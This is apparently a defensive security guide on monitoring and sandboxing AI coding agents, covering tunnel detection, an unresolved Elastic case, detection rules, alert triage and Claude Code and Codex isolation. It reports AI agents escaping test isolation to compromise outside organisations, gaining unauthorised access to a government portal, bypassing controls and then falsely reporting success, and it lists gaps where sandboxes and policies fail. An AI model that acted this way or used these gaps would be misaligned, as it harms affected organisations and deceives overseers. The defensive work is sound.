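A reverse tunnel is an outbound connection through which outsiders can reach a service on the machine. Besides sharing unfinished work, developers use one to let an outside service send test messages to their laptop. It works as follows:

1. A program on the laptop connects out to a tunnel company's server.
2. The company assigns a public web address to that connection.
3. A visitor opens the address and reaches the company's server.
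4. The server sends the visitor's request down the connection that the laptop opened.
5. The program on the laptop passes the request to the local service and returns the reply.

A tunnel lets an outsider reach the machine through an outbound connection, so a firewall rule that blocks inbound traffic doesn't stop them. The useful signs are a tunnel program starting, a connection to a tunnel provider, or a startup entry that restarts the tunnel.

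Elastic's *Unusual Network Connection to Suspicious Web Service* covers tunnel services such as ngrok, but also Google Drive, Slack and Discord, so an alert doesn't necessarily mean a tunnel. Version 4 exempts programs signed by Apple, including the command-line tools supplied with macOS, so a team using that version needs another rule for transfers by those tools. Datadog's *Service exposed using ngrok* is narrower and fires when a program connects to ngrok's tunnel server.

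Fishbein describes an AI code editor that started PowerShell, which opened a named ngrok tunnel with the user's own access token. The purpose was harmless, but the tunnel still exposed the machine to the internet. In another of her cases, Codex triggered an alert for a "possible reverse TCP shell" by looking for a free port on the same machine and starting a Python script. Tunnel rules should therefore ignore connections that stay on the machine.

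### Elastic's tunnel case, July 2026

The Mac from the first section shows how these signals look together. Elastic reached it on July 23 by two routes, one starting from a contacted domain's poor reputation and the other from a group of behaviour alerts. The machine had been producing alerts for three days:

| Date | Activity | Alert |
|---|---|---|
| July 20 | VPN and tunnel software appeared, including `pritunl-client` | Malicious file, plus alerts about programs gathering system information |
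| July 21 | A shell ran a Python script from `/tmp` that contacted an analytics service, and `cat` wrote to Claude Code's memory file | Suspicious Python script with a network connection |
| July 22 | AI tools started many more programs than before | The rule that records such starts as context |
| July 23 | Logins to temporary addresses, a published local service and startup entries | Several, described below |

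Commercial VPN software often triggers malware alerts, so the first day's alerts are weak evidence on their own. On July 23, Claude Code sessions ran with permission-bypass flags.

A shell under Claude Code repeatedly requested the login page at a temporary `lhr.life` address from localhost.run, a free tunnel service, until the request succeeded. It then sent a username and password with `curl` and asked for a summary of spending. The session made a similar login through a temporary Cloudflare address and requested figures for spending and advertisements. Elastic's rule *Unusual Network Connection to Suspicious Top Level Domain* fired at this stage, presumably because of the `.life` ending. None of the rules Elastic lists checked for the password.

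**The published service.** The session started `cloudflared`, Cloudflare's tunnel program, and contacted Cloudflare's service for temporary tunnels. This triggered the suspicious web service rule. Elastic did not capture the program's arguments, so the command it gives is a reconstruction. Elastic's product also flagged an `ngrok` program in the project folder as malicious.

The session wrote and loaded several startup entries (LaunchAgents), including ones named `server`, `ngrok`, `lhr`, `tunnel` and `watchdog`. It set the watchdog to run every 60 seconds, and another command checked that the public login page still responded. Elastic's *Persistence via GenAI Tool* rule fired at this stage.

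**The process check.** The session used `pgrep` to look for related running programs, which set off a low-severity rule for process discovery.

The innocent explanation is that a developer wanted to check an advertising dashboard from elsewhere and asked the agent to keep it online. The agent would then have published the dashboard, tested the login and added a program to restart the tunnel. The startup entry named `lhr` supports this explanation because it suggests the `lhr.life` address led back to the same Mac. The process check is also consistent with it.

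An intruder who wanted lasting access to the dashboard would need the same tunnel, login test and startup entries. The loop that waited for the login page also resembles malware contacting its controller. Some status messages were in Russian, but that is better evidence of the writer's language than of the messages' purpose.

Elastic says the password was sent in plaintext, although its published commands use HTTPS addresses. The password was readable in the process record and probably by the tunnel company, but not by everyone on the network path.

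Elastic leaves the case unresolved. The developer's original request would probably have helped most to resolve it, followed by the tunnel company's record of who had connected. Even without knowing the intent, the team could reasonably have taken the tunnel down while asking the developer about it, because a password-protected admin page was reachable from the internet and set to return after a restart.

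### A rule for a secret read followed by an upload

No rule in that case connected the steps. Elastic's *EQL syntax reference* describes a query language that can connect such steps by matching events that occur in a given order, fall within a set time and share a field value.

Elastic's existing sequence rules use short windows and simple links between events. *GenAI Process Performing Encoding/Chunking Prior to Network Activity* matches when the same process encodes or compresses data and then opens a network connection within 30 seconds. That can work for a Python script, but programs on its list such as `gzip` and `base64` don't normally open network connections themselves. *Sensitive File Access followed by Compression* also links events by process. *Launch Service Creation and Immediate Loading* links them by machine, which would be too broad here because the developer and the agent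 share one.

For an agent, the natural link is the ancestor process. If `cat` reads a key and `curl` sends it, the two are different processes, but both descend from the agent. Elastic's rule for alerts from agents' descendants finds this link by searching each process's list of ancestors for an agent's identifier. EQL joins events only on equal values, so a team should copy that identifier into its own field as events arrive. The rule below assumes this field and three others that the team would add:

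```
sequence by host.id, team.agent_id with maxspan=10m
  [file where event.action == "open"
     and team.is_secret == true
     and team.in_project == false]
  [network where event.action == "connection_attempted"
     and team.expected_destination == false]
```

EQL skips events with an empty join field, so the rule ignores events without an agent ancestor. The field `expected_destination` depends on both the program and the destination. It is true when the agent connects to its model API, when npm connects to the package registry, and when the deployment tool connects to the company's cloud account.

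Suppose the agent starts `cat`, which opens `~/.aws/credentials` at 10:00:00. Two seconds later, the agent sends the output to its model API, which the rule allows. At 10:00:06, the agent starts `curl`, which connects to an unknown address, and the rule triggers an alert. The same read followed by a normal deployment produces no alert.

The rule detects a connection but doesn't confirm an upload. A team with a decrypting proxy can change the second condition to require a request that carries data. A search through the home folder may meet the first condition by opening a key file that nobody was looking for. The rule also misses theft through an expected destination, as in the GitHub example.

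### Choosing the time window

A longer window catches slower thefts but also links more unrelated events. Suppose agents across a company legitimately read 200 secrets outside their projects each day, and that each agent makes an average of one unexpected but harmless connection every two hours. If reads and connections are independent, a window of *W* minutes produces this many false alarms a day:

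200 × (1 − e^(−*W*/120))

| Window | False alarms per day | A theft it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | About 1 | A program that waits five minutes before connecting |
| 10 minutes | 16 | A scheduled job that connects an hour later |
| 2 hours | 126 | A program that connects the next day |

The first two rows list the delays for the LiteLLM malware's service and the scheduled job in Bao and colleagues' test. The service and the job both ran outside the agent's process tree, so a longer window alone would not have connected them to the agent.

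The false-alarm figures are only illustrative. Reads and connections often belong to the same task, so a short window may produce more false alarms than the formula predicts. A team should run the rule over a month of its own records with several window lengths before choosing one.

In thirty seconds, an agent working at the pace of Sysdig's session could run about 15 commands between the read and the upload. But if it has to wait for the developer's approval, the gap can easily exceed ten minutes.

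The rule's schedule can also shorten the window. A reply on Elastic's forum explains that a rule can't find a sequence longer than the period it searches, even if `maxspan` allows it. Elastic's encoding rule runs every five minutes and searches the last nine. On that schedule, our ten-minute rule would never match events more than nine minutes apart. It would catch events six minutes apart only if the upload happened within three minutes of the next run, which is 60% of the time. To catch every sequence of up to ten minutes, a rule that runs every five minutes would have to search at least the last 15 minutes, plus any delay before events arrive.

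EQL also keeps only one unfinished match per agent at each step. If the agent reads a production key and then a test key, the alert lists only the test key. A completed match uses up the read, so a harmless connection can trigger the alert while a later connection that steals the key is left out. The analyst should review every secret read and every unexpected connection in the window, not just the pair in the alert.

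Tether avoids the time window by labelling files. A sensitive file's label passes to its copies and stays on them until they are overwritten or deleted, so Tether would block the second upload in the GitHub example no matter how long the agent waited. It runs each command in a disposable copy of the file system and releases the changes and network requests only if they comply with the policy.

Sistla and colleagues tested it on two sets of coding tasks. It stopped every attack it could trace and wrongly blocked 2.3% of harmless runs in one set and 5.0% in the other. These figures exclude attacks that passed through background services or databases, and attacks that broke no data-flow rule. At the six to nine requests a day estimated earlier, a 5% error rate would wrongly block each developer about once every two or three days. Benchmark tasks are probably longer than ordinary requests, so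 the real rate may be lower.

A team without file labels can run two versions of the sequence rule, one with a 30-second window that raises a high-severity alert for any secret outside the project, and one with a two-hour window that raises a medium-severity alert only for production keys. If production keys made up five of the 200 daily reads, the longer window would add about three false alarms a day, compared with 126 if it covered all the reads.

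## Sorting and tuning the alerts

Someone still has to read the alerts that the rules in the last three sections produce, and most of them will concern ordinary work. Intezer, a company that sells automated alert triage, has measured the mix. In its study of August 2026, Fishbein reports that the company reviewed about 16.9 million customer alerts and found that about 73,000 of them, or 0.43%, involved AI tools. Intezer sorted those 73,000 as follows:

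| Category | What it covers | Share | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | Legitimate activity that set off a rule written before agents existed | 94.1% | 68,700 |
| Unsafe use | A real exposure without a break-in, such as an agent running with its permission prompts off | 5.8% | 4,200 |
| Real attack | A confirmed break-in | 0.02% | 15 |

Because of rounding, the number of attacks could be anywhere from 11 to 18.

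Intezer's automated system had already handled the same alerts. It closed 81.7% without showing them to anyone, flagged about 13% for follow-up and escalated 5.4%, or about 3,900, to a person. It rated 79.8% as benign, while Intezer later sorted 94.1% as noise, so it must have rated at least 10,000 harmless alerts as suspicious or malicious. It also escalated about 300 fewer alerts than there were exposures and attacks, so even if every escalation was correct, it flagged or closed some real exposures instead of escalating them.

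Intezer did the sorting itself, and Fishbein doesn't explain how its staff confirmed that an action was legitimate. Intezer also sells software for closing false alarms, so it has a commercial interest in a result of 94% noise. None of the three categories fits a case like Elastic's tunnel, where the evidence was inconclusive. The attacks Fishbein describes were mainly phishing emails that used the names of AI companies as bait, which monitoring on developers' machines wouldn't normally detect.

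Her growth figures don't obviously agree either. She reports that AI-related alerts rose by 685% from February to June, to 7.9 times the earlier number, but later writes that they grew "18-fold in six months". A longer period could explain the difference, since the February-to-June rate of about 67% a month would give a 22-fold rise in six months. But Fishbein describes reporting as stable across regions only from February, so growth over a longer period may partly reflect changes in reporting, which makes 685% the safer figure.

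### Choosing what the alerts should find

Suppose a team builds a filter that keeps 95% of the alerts that matter and removes 90% of the rest. Its precision is the share of the remaining alerts that matter. If *p* is the share that mattered before filtering:

precision = 0.95*p* ÷ (0.95*p* + 0.10(1 − *p*))

The result for Intezer's 73,000 alerts depends on what the team counts as mattering:

| | Only attacks matter | Attacks and unsafe use matter |
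|---|---|---|
| Alerts that matter | 15 | 4,250 |
| Of these, the filter keeps | 14 | 4,040 |
| Other alerts it keeps | 7,300 | 6,880 |
| Precision | 0.2% | 37% |

At ten minutes per alert, analysts would need about 85 hours to find one attack, but 27 minutes to find one attack or exposure. To reach 50% precision for attacks alone, the filter would have to remove 99.98% of the alerts that aren't attacks. If unsafe use also counted as a correct alert, removing 94% of the other alerts would be enough.

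Alerts about agents should aim mainly at exposures, such as an open tunnel or a dump of stored passwords. An analyst can close a tunnel without proving who wanted it open, and an intruder who opens the same kind of tunnel will set off the same alert.

The 37% may still overstate how well the filter works. Fishbein names permission-bypass flags as the main form of unsafe use, and sessions with those flags are also her largest source of false alarms. If most of the 4,200 exposures are launches with a bypass flag, analysts would mostly be reading a list of developers who use one. The Hacker News suggests disabling Claude Code's bypass mode through managed settings, which would prevent those alerts.

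### How often agents cause harm

Intezer found no confirmed attack by a company's own agent, but in the same year agents under test reached outside systems at several organisations. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI describes how its models got past the isolation of internal security tests and compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Anthropic's models gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems in six of the 141,006 test runs reviewed. The UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* lists 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs.

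In these tests, agents were given hacking challenges with some of the usual safeguards off, whereas the agents at Intezer's customers were mostly doing software work. Anthropic's rate is about one run in 23,500 and AISI's is one in 12. Because the rate varies this much with the set-up, neither figure is a reliable estimate for a developer's laptop. AISI also reports no clear indication of similar activity outside testing.

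An agent may access systems without authorisation even when it hasn't been given a hacking task. Help Net Security's *Most companies count AI agents as insiders* (2026) describes an agent that gained unauthorised access to an Australian government statistics portal while researching public spending on medicines.

Intezer's finding also covers only activity that raised an alert. Anthropic reached two of the three affected organisations, and neither had noticed the intrusion. In ITPro's *After recent hacks, enterprises need to gain control of their own AI*, Zack Korman, who runs an AI security company, points out that OpenAI had all the logs of its agents' activity and still didn't catch it. An agent that behaved this way on a customer's machine might never have appeared in Intezer's data. Even if every attack raised an alert, zero cases in 73,000 would be compatible with a true rate as high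 as about one in 24,000 alerts.

Agents can also cause harm without an attacker. *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, from the data-security vendor Cyera, collects 188 such cases. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, from METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, lists 44 cases of agents clearly acting against their users' intentions. Neither source reports how many sessions went well, so these counts can't be converted into rates.

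How often agents cause harm in ordinary coding is still unknown, and surveys don't measure it. Help Net Security reports that 95% of 600 security chiefs surveyed by the vendor Trellix linked an AI system to an insider incident in the past year, but that figure covers any linked incident, however minor.

Korman judges monitoring by whether it would catch such behaviour, and a full log store doesn't prove that it would. A team can test this by having an agent open a tunnel to a harmless test page and read a decoy key, then checking whether an analyst receives the alert and can trace it to the session.

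### Working through an alert

Before agents, if a developer knew nothing about a suspicious command, the analyst had good reason to suspect an intruder. Fishbein points out that an agent may now have run the command without the developer noticing, so the analyst first has to find out whether one did.

1. **Was it an agent?** Look for an agent among the process's ancestors and for a matching hook or log entry. If there is neither, investigate a possible intruder as before. If there is an agent, check what started it, because malware can launch one too.
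2. **What was it asked to do?** Read the developer's request, then the files and web pages the agent read before the action, since any of them could contain a prompt injection. A long, unattended task with repeated failures deserves more suspicion. Korman considers such tasks much riskier than a back-and-forth chat, and AISI thinks near-impossible tasks push models towards breaking rules.
3. **Did it leave its project?** Compare the files, accounts and addresses it used with those the project normally needs.
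4. **What changed?** List everything that outlasts the session, including startup entries, scheduled jobs, open tunnels, installed packages, pushed code and the agent's own memory files, which can influence later sessions.
5. **What must be revoked?** Include every secret in any file the agent read or printed, even if it used only one of them.

An agent's own summary of its actions is poor evidence. Paul Cragg of the security company NormCyber warns in ITPro that an agent may delete data or bypass a control and then report that the task succeeded. He advises checking the agent's claims against system logs that it can't alter.

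An analyst has to stop some actions before getting all five answers. Trellix's respondents estimated that they take about seven hours to detect an insider incident and another eight to respond, while the agent in Sysdig's session ran a command every two seconds. The team should agree in advance which actions an analyst may stop before contacting the developer, including open tunnels and uploads in progress.

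To decide which passwords to revoke, an analyst needs to check the agent's earlier sessions as well as the alert. *A missing config file triggered an AI agent to leak passwords* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes a security vendor's finding that a coding agent repeatedly read whole configuration files containing live passwords across ten sessions. An analyst who looked only at the last session would date the exposure too late and could miss passwords read in the first nine. New passwords would also leak in the next session unless someone fixed the missing file that had sent the agent searching.

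When the evidence fits both a harmless and a hostile explanation, Elastic recommends writing down both. The team should close such a case as "unresolved" rather than as a false alarm. Otherwise, a rule that finds many real but ambiguous exposures will look inaccurate, and someone may later switch it off.

### Writing exceptions

The quickest way to reduce false alarms is to exempt the agent and all its descendant processes. A narrower exception also specifies the action, the path and the destination. The table compares the two exceptions for events from earlier sections. The narrow one applies only when an agent uses a system tool to download an installer from python.org.

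| Event below the agent | Whole process tree exempt | Narrow exception |
|---|---|---|
| Codex downloads the Python installer | No alert | No alert |
| The malicious LiteLLM package runs decoded code | No alert | Alert |
| A script writes to the Windows startup folder | No alert | Alert |
| The agent opens a reverse tunnel | No alert | Alert |

Exempting an agent's process tree from alerts also exempts anything the agent installs or runs, including code that neither the developer nor the agent's vendor has seen. With an editor such as Cursor, the exemption can also cover the developer's own terminal. An intruder who runs a command anywhere in that tree would set off fewer alerts than on a machine without an agent.

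Matching the agent by name alone is weak too, since any program can be named `claude.exe`. HawkinsOperations, a security practitioner's site, advises tracing the program's full path to a known, versioned software package before writing an exception, and warns against a global exclusion list. If the EDR product records signatures, the exception should also require the vendor's signature.

Fishbein's data include an alert that suits a narrow exception. At one customer, a rule flagged `expand.exe`, a Windows program that unpacks compressed files, for supposedly copying an attacker's tools from one machine to another. A developer's agent was in fact setting up a shell environment. An exception could look like this:

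```
EXCEPTION to the rule "tool copied between machines"

  ancestor     coding agent with the vendor's signature,
               at its normal installation path
  program      expand.exe with Microsoft's signature
  source       an archive on this machine
  destination  the session's project folder or the
               agent's own tools folder
  machines     developer workstations only
  effect       raise no alert, but keep the event
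  owner        the person who approved the exception
  review       after 90 days, or when the agent updates
```

The alert would still appear if the same program unpacked an archive from another computer, so the exception doesn't stop the rule from catching what its writers intended.

Before switching the exception on, the team can run it against last month's alerts and read a random sample of those it would have removed. If all 300 alerts in a sample are harmless, up to about 1% of the removed alerts could still matter. To rule out attacks as rare as Intezer's 0.02% figure, the team would have to read about 15,000 alerts. It should also replay records of known attacks, such as the LiteLLM case, and confirm that they still raise alerts.

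### Tuning old rules or keeping severe alerts

Fishbein first recommends tuning the old rules that fire most often at high severity. The `expand.exe` rule produced 55% of the "critical" verdicts in her AI-related data, so one exception at one customer could have removed more than half of them. Fewer false alarms would also make real exposures easier to notice.

Elastic prioritizes keeping severe alerts, including those for passwords in web requests, reverse tunnels and startup entries, even when Claude or Cursor is in the process tree. These actions can expose the machine whatever the developer intended. However, Elastic bases this mainly on one unresolved session, which gives little idea of how many such alerts a team would have to read.

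The two positions overlap considerably. Fishbein also tells teams to search for tunnels and permission-bypass flags without waiting for an alert, and Elastic treats an agent's routine child processes as background information. They differ most on credential alerts. In Fishbein's data, every alert about credential theft by an agent was legitimate work or a faulty detection, which could tempt a team to loosen those rules. Sophos would tune some rules for known agents but keep others active, because decrypting browser passwords is risky whoever starts it.

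Sophos is right about credentials, because a decrypted password can end up in a log or transcript even when the agent's purpose is harmless. A team can start by tuning the alerts where the path or destination separates harmless cases from dangerous ones, as with `expand.exe`. For credential alerts, it is safer to change what the agent does, for example by replacing a skill that decrypts browser data, and to allow exceptions only for tools that someone has reviewed.

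The share of a rule's alerts that are benign helps show which rules need tuning. For all but one of Fishbein's noisiest rules, that share was between 77% and 99%. The exception was a rule for ClickFix, a trick in which a web page persuades someone to run a malicious command. Only 37% of that rule's alerts were benign. It fired on agents that developers had launched with `--yolo`, so loosening it would have hidden many sessions that Fishbein considered unsafe.

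### Suppress, log, alert or block

Few companies automatically block an agent that goes beyond its job. In a Cloud Security Alliance survey of 418 professionals, cited in PYMNTS's *CrowdStrike Lets Security Teams Kill Rogue AI Agents*, 11% said they do, 38% said they wait for a person to approve the action, and 24% said they only log it.

Different out-of-scope actions need different responses. The table below is a starting point for developers' workstations. "Suppress" means an exception closes an alert from an existing rule but keeps the event. "Log" means the event is used only as context for other alerts.

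| Action by an agent or its descendants | Response | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's own installer or updater sets off a malware rule | Suppress | The signature and path match the vendor's |
| Claude Code requests its own keychain entry | Suppress | Claude Code is an ancestor of the request |
| A system tool unpacks a local archive into the project | Suppress | The archive came from an approved source |
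| The agent starts shells or long chains of interpreters | Log | No decoded or unapproved code runs |
| The agent reads the project's `.env` file | Log | Alert if an unexpected connection follows |
| The agent starts with a permission-bypass flag | Log | Alert if company policy forbids the flag |
| A system tool downloads a file | Log | Alert if the address is unapproved and the file then runs |
| The agent reads a secret outside the project for the first time in a month | Alert | High severity if several different files follow within an hour |
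| An interpreter decodes text and runs it as code | Alert | Exempt the company's own scripts by hash |
| A reverse tunnel opens | Alert | Close it while asking the developer, unless the company has approved it |
| A package installer starts a coding agent | Alert | Check which package did it |
| A program decrypts saved browser passwords | Block | Exempt only reviewed skills, by hash |
| A program dumps the decrypted keychain or copies another process's memory | Block | Let the agent request a single keychain entry instead |
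| A script writes to a startup location | Block | The developer can approve the entry |

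## Restricting dangerous programs

EDR software blocks an action when one of its rules recognises something harmful. A company can also decide in advance which programs may run on a developer's machine and what those programs may reach. Three layers can enforce that decision:

| Layer | What enforces it | What the decision depends on | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command rules and hooks | The agent | The text of the tool call | That agent's calls |
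| Application control | The operating system, or a service working with it | The program's signer, hash or path | Programs on the machine, whoever starts them |
| Sandbox | The operating system | The file or address a process tries to reach | The agent's commands and their descendants |

Before an agent runs `curl` to download a file, it compares the command with its rules. When `curl` starts, application control checks whether the program is permitted. When `curl` tries to connect, the sandbox checks whether it may reach that address.

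### Command rules and blocking hooks

Claude Code checks its deny rules first, then its ask rules, then its allow rules, and uses the first match. A narrow allow rule therefore can't make an exception to a broad deny rule. According to Anthropic, a rule that denies all `aws` commands also blocks `aws s3 ls`, even if another rule allows exactly that command. An administrator who wants the exception has to write narrower deny rules.

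Codex compares the start of a command, argument by argument, with each rule. A rule for `gh pr view` matches `gh pr view 7888`. If several rules match, Codex applies the strictest one. According to OpenAI's *Rules*, which describes the feature as experimental, administrators can add examples of commands that should and shouldn't match. Codex checks the examples when it loads the rule, so a mistake shows up before anyone relies on the rule.

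Both agents split a chain of commands and check each part, so permission for `git add` doesn't cover a deletion that follows it. Codex does this only for simple scripts. It treats a more complex script as a single bash command, so rules about the programs inside it may not apply. A company that relies on command rules therefore also needs a rule for the shell itself. OpenAI's sample policy for administrators includes one that makes Codex ask before running the shell.

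An allow rule lets a command run without asking the user. In Codex, it also lets the command run outside the sandbox. In Claude Code, it also approves a retry outside the sandbox if the first attempt fails, unless an administrator has disabled such retries. Allow rules for programs that start other programs, such as `npx`, need particular care because they approve whatever the program starts.

A blocking hook can apply the company's own logic to the full command. In Claude Code, a hook can refuse a call that an allow rule would permit, but a hook's approval can't override a deny rule. However, on a machine with neither managed settings nor a company login, plugins called mods can approve calls that a rule or hook has refused.

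These controls depend on the agent recognising what a command will do. Anthropic warns that a command rule covers the form of the command that Claude usually writes and "isn't a security boundary around the program". A rule against reading a file applies to Claude's own file tools and to common commands such as `cat`, but not to a Python script that opens the file itself. The general reason, according to NVIDIA, is that the agent can't see or control what another process does after starting it.

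Managed settings keep developers from removing the rules. In Claude Code, `disableBypassPermissionsMode` turns off the mode that skips permission prompts. OpenAI's *Managed configuration* does the same for Codex in two lines:

```toml
allowed_approval_policies = ["untrusted", "on-request"]
allowed_sandbox_modes = ["read-only", "workspace-write"]
```

The lists omit the never-ask policy and the full-access mode. If a developer starts Codex with `--yolo`, it uses a permitted mode instead and shows a notice.

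Both agents can lose their policy and keep running. Codex can fetch its requirements from OpenAI's servers, but as of June 2026, it started without them if the fetch failed and the machine had no valid copy. Putting the same requirements in a system file on each machine prevents this.

Claude Code can receive managed settings from several sources. By default, it uses the highest-ranked source that contains any policy and ignores most of what the others contain, according to Anthropic's *Deploy managed settings*. If the security team bans bypass mode in a file and a colleague later sets a default model in Anthropic's web console, the ban would apparently stop applying without warning, because the console outranks the file. The `/status` command shows which sources Claude Code skipped, and since version 2.1.242 an administrator can tell it to merge the sources.

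The main drawback is that someone has to write the policy separately for each agent the company allows and check it again when an agent changes. Developers with administrator rights on their own machines can still remove the configuration, as Elastic acknowledges about its hooks.

### Application control

Application control uses the operating system to enforce which programs may run. Windows has App Control for Business and the older AppLocker. Santa is an open-source tool for macOS, and fapolicyd is a service for Linux. App Control, AppLocker and fapolicyd have a trial setting, often called audit mode, which lets programs run but records what the rules would have blocked. Santa's Monitor mode lets unknown programs run and logs them, but still blocks any program that has a block rule.

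| Product | How it identifies a program | Useful difference |
|---|---|---|
| App Control for Business | Signer, hash, path or details stored in the file | One policy covers every user of the machine |
| AppLocker | Signer, hash or path | A rule can apply to one user or group |
| Santa | Signing certificate, developer's team, signing identifier or hash | It can trust programs that a listed compiler produces |
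| fapolicyd | A list of trusted files, mostly from the package manager, plus rules about files and processes | It can also check script files when a process opens them |

How a rule identifies a program determines most of the maintenance. A file name is the weakest identifier because anyone can rename a copy. A path stays valid through updates, but the agent uses the developer's account, so a path rule protects only if that account can't write to the folder. A hash identifies one exact file, so every update needs a new rule. A signer rule covers future versions, but also everything else the signer has published. A rule for Apple's signature, for example, would cover the programs that ran the JavaScript files in Elastic's `/tmp` case.

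Developers also create new programs constantly. Each build of a C program has a new hash and usually no signature from a known publisher, so a strict allowlist would block developers from running their own work. The usual fix is to allow anything in the build folder, but the agent can write there too. Santa offers a narrower exception for programs built by a trusted compiler, although the agent can also run that compiler.

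Palo Alto Networks' *A Quarter of Innovation with Koi Agentic Endpoint Security* (2026) announces a rule that blocks programs in `/tmp` and similar folders. It would stop a downloaded program there, but not a Python script, because the program that starts is the Python interpreter. It could also break ordinary tests, since Go's test command builds a program and runs it from the temporary folder. Before switching the rule on, a team should use the product's feature that lists the programs and machines the rule would affect.

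A denylist blocks only the programs it lists, so it has to include substitutes too, like the `bitsadmin` that Codex tried after `certutil`. An allowlist blocks unknown programs, including new malware, but on a developer's machine somebody has to approve new tools almost every day. Most companies can manage the work of maintaining a short denylist of old system tools. A full allowlist suits machines with a fixed job better than developers' laptops.

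### What an allowed interpreter can do

Developers and their agents need shells, Python and `curl`. An interpreter can open files, connect to the network and start other programs through functions in the language or its standard library, so a permitted interpreter can do the work of most forbidden tools. For example, an agent that can't run `curl` may still be able to download a file with Python.

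Application control can restrict some scripts. Under an App Control policy, PowerShell limits what untrusted scripts can do, and fapolicyd can block a process from opening an untrusted script file. But the standard Python interpreter doesn't check the policy, and an interpreter can also run code that was never in a file.

Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ClawLess*, express the problem in terms of permissions. Let *f* be a sensitive file and *s* an outbound connection:

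may read(*f*) ⇒ *f* is in the agent's context

*f* is in the agent's context AND may write(*s*) ⇒ leaked(*f*)

Neither line mentions a program. If an agent may both read the file and use the connection, Lu and colleagues treat the file as leaked, because nobody can predict what the agent will do with it. A fixed policy therefore has to deny one of the two permissions. Their alternative lets the agent use the network only until it reads a sensitive file.

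Taken literally, that rule would stop a coding agent the next time it called its model. A company would have to exempt the model's API and accept that the provider receives the contents of what was read. It could then block every other connection after the read, regardless of which program tries to open it.

Limits on files and network addresses are more useful than a long list of program names because they apply equally to `curl`, Python and a program the agent compiled a minute ago.

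### How the sandbox works

Seatbelt, which comes with macOS, limits a process to the operations permitted by a profile. On Linux, bubblewrap starts a command with its own view of the file system, in which most folders can be read-only. Landlock restricts the files a process and its descendants can reach, and seccomp filters the system calls a process can make. If a sandboxed Python script tries to change `~/.zshrc`, the operating system blocks the change, even if the script starts a shell to make it.

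Two common agents use these tools differently:

| | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| macOS | Seatbelt | Seatbelt |
| Linux | bubblewrap, with an optional seccomp filter | bubblewrap, with Landlock as a fallback |
| Windows | None, except inside WSL2 | Separate user accounts and firewall rules |
| On by default? | No | Yes |
| Default write access | The project and a temporary folder | The project and temporary folders |
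| Default read access | Nearly the whole computer | Nearly the whole computer |
| Default network access | A question for each new domain | None |

These details change quickly. Willison's *OpenAI Codex CLI Sandbox Implementation Analysis* (2025) described a Linux sandbox that used Landlock for files and seccomp for the network. Six months later, Vaughan's *Codex CLI Sandbox Internals* (2026) showed Codex starting commands through bubblewrap. OpenOxide's *Platform Isolation*, a third-party description of the code, calls Landlock a backup for machines without bubblewrap.

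By default, neither Claude Code nor Codex protects the developer's keys from being read. Claude Code has no built-in list of credential files, so an administrator has to name the folders to block. Codex accepts a similar list, but on native Windows the list covers only Codex's file tools, not the commands Codex runs in a shell.

Claude Code can also let a command use a token without exposing the token to it. The command gets a placeholder, and a proxy outside the sandbox puts the real token into requests to approved hosts. The proxy has to decrypt the traffic to make the substitution, and that feature is still experimental. Lu and colleagues describe a similar "visible" permission, which lets an agent refer to a credential but not read it.

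The proxy also enforces the list of permitted domains by checking host names. On Linux, a sandboxed command can reach the network only through the proxy. Anthropic warns that the proxy accepts the name the program gives and normally doesn't inspect the encrypted content. A program may therefore be able to reach a host outside the list. If the list includes broad entries such as `github.com`, a program could also steal data through a permitted service.

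Several settings determine whether a command runs in Claude Code's sandbox at all:

- If a required package is missing, Claude Code runs commands without the sandbox. Setting `failIfUnavailable` makes it exit instead.
- If a command fails in the sandbox, Claude may try it again outside. Setting `allowUnsandboxedCommands` to `false` prevents this.
- Commands listed in `excludedCommands` run with the developer's full access. Administrators can stop a repository from adding entries, but not a developer.

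The sandbox covers only shell commands. Claude's file tools, hooks and local MCP servers run outside it, so a sandbox rule against reading `~/.ssh` doesn't stop the built-in Read tool. A deny rule in the permission settings applies to both the Read tool and shell commands, because Claude Code adds those rules to the sandbox's configuration. To isolate all of these components together, a company can run the whole agent in a container, a virtual machine or Anthropic's separate sandbox program.

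Maintenance is mostly fixing tools that break. Docker doesn't work in Claude Code's sandbox, and neither do most database clients, because they don't use the proxy. On a Mac, git can't reach a server over SSH, and some tools written in Go reject the server's certificate. For each failure, someone has to change a setting, switch tools or add an exception, and every exception for a whole command removes some of the protection.

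### Building a sandbox on Windows

Codex originally had no sandbox on Windows, so developers had to approve nearly every command or give the agent full access. Wiesen, in *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows*, explains why the system's own tools didn't fit:

- AppContainer isolates programs that know in advance what they need, whereas a coding agent may start almost anything.
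- Windows Sandbox provides a temporary virtual machine, away from the developer's actual files and tools. Windows Home doesn't include it.
- Integrity levels stop less trusted processes from changing more trusted files. To let the agent write to a project, OpenAI would have had to open that project to every low-trust process on the machine.

OpenAI's first version controlled file writes with an artificial security identity. Windows allowed a write only if both the developer and that identity had permission. It had no comparable control over network access. It set environment variables that directed traffic to a dead address, but any program that ignored them could still connect.

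The Windows firewall could enforce a network block, but OpenAI couldn't limit it to commands run by Codex. A firewall rule for `python.exe` would have blocked every Python program on the machine, including the developer's own. OpenAI solved this by creating two local accounts, and Codex now runs each command under one of them. The firewall blocks network access for only one of the accounts. The setup requires administrator rights and must give the new accounts read access to the developer's files.

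The separate accounts may also protect the developer's saved browser passwords, since a command running under a Codex account shouldn't be able to decrypt them. The accounts could also help with application control, which generally can't detect whether an agent started a program. AppLocker can apply a rule to one user, so an administrator could in principle block `certutil` for the Codex accounts only. Wiesen doesn't describe this use, and a team would have to test whether it interferes with the sandbox.

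### NVIDIA's nine controls

NVIDIA's security testers consider three controls mandatory and recommend six more. Their main concern is prompt injection, and they leave aside the risk that a model makes a mistake.

| Control | Status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Block network access except to known-good places | Mandatory | Prevents data theft and remote control of the machine |
| Block writes outside the workspace | Mandatory | Some files there run automatically or can redirect data, and a planted program could outlast the session |
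| Block writes to agent configuration everywhere, including the workspace | Mandatory | Hooks and MCP servers often run outside the sandbox, and a changed file can affect everyone who copies the repository |
| Block reads outside the workspace | Recommended | Makes the machine harder to explore |
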